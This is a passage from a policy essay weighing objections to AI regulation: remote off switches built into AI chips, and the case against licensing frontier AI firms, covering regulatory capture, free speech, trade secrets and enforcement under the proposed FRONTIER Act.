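The most practical objection is that these chips do not exist yet. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible but expect that early ones may have to compromise on security. Anthropic has already promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, and a rule that covered only new chips would leave the old ones running for years. The designers also acknowledge that their system could govern only the most advanced AI.

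A remote off switch could be misused or triggered by mistake. A thief who stole the signing keys, or an engineer who sent out a faulty update, could shut down computers that hospitals and banks depend on. A government could use it against a company it disliked, a risk that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes easy to imagine. Foreign buyers might prefer Chinese chips to ones that Washington could disable. Petrie and colleagues address part of this concern by proposing an open design that outsiders can examine and rules that several states would have to approve together. This might reassure foreign buyers, but an American regulator would then need other governments' consent to punish an American company.

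Nor would the chips make officials any braver about withholding a license from a firm whose service the public needs.

### The case against licensing AI firms

In May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain capability level and could revoke those licenses. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. By September 2026, OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Congress could write such rules to require audits and incident reports without requiring a license.

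When a leading company asked for licenses, critics suspected it of trying to keep out competitors. A firm with billions in revenue can afford lawyers and audits that a newcomer cannot, and an agency with a few large licensees may be slow to approve another. Critics often cite banking as an example because the number of new American banks fell from over 100 a year to almost none after the 2008 financial crisis. But Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated in 2014 that at least 75% of that fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable.

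High thresholds would also protect newcomers. A start-up that has spent $200 million on AI would be exempt from the FRONTIER Act's audits, which begin at $1 billion. The audits would then apply to the companies that critics accuse of wanting them. A fast-growing challenger would still become subject to the rules just as it became a serious rival, so the cost of compliance at the threshold matters.

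Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a harder objection to answer because there are good examples of it. The FAA let Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft, and the NRC bargained with FirstEnergy over a safety deadline at Davis-Besse. An AI regulator would depend even more on the companies, which employ most of the experts. Private verifiers also have a conflict of interest, because the company pays them. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring government licenses for verifiers and rules on conflicts of interest, but a verifier with only four or five possible clients will not want to lose one.

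An opposite fear is that the regulator will serve the president, since officials could delay a critic's license and speed up an ally's. But they can already do something similar without a licensing law, as the June order showed. Anthropic objected to that order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in a statute. A license with published grounds and a right of appeal would protect a company more than an unpublished directive does, if courts enforced the limits.

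The free speech objection depends on what the license controls. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required filmmakers to get a censor's approval before showing a film, because it did not guarantee a prompt court decision. In 1999 a federal appeals panel applied similar reasoning to export licenses for encryption software, though the court later withdrew that opinion. A company could argue that a model's code, or the text it generates, is speech, and that a hold on its release is censorship. The government would answer that it is regulating dangerous conduct, regardless of the content of the model's output. Courts have not settled the question. An access rule is easier to defend than a release rule because it does not depend on content, but a regulator that enforced access by blocking releases would still face the objection.

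Companies also worry about their trade secrets. Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, warned that aggressive audits could endanger them. The FRONTIER Act would let companies require auditors to work on the premises and restrict their copying and note-taking. Those limits lower A, the cost of access, and probably do more to win cooperation than a slightly larger fine would. Companies could also use them to obstruct audits, so the bill would require verifiers to report any material limit on their access.

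J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that without enough federal employees to enforce it, such a law would be "just words on paper". Licensing would not solve that problem, and might make it worse if the agency's few experts spent their time processing applications.

Most sanctions on the ladder do not require a license. Congress could create a duty to admit inspectors and back it with revenue-based fines, court orders and a power to hold the next release, much as securities law makes companies publish audited accounts without licensing them to do business. Only the lapse of permission requires a license, and Congress could limit that to training by the very largest developers. This would not affect small firms or existing customers, but enforcing it would still require a way to tell what the chips were being used for.
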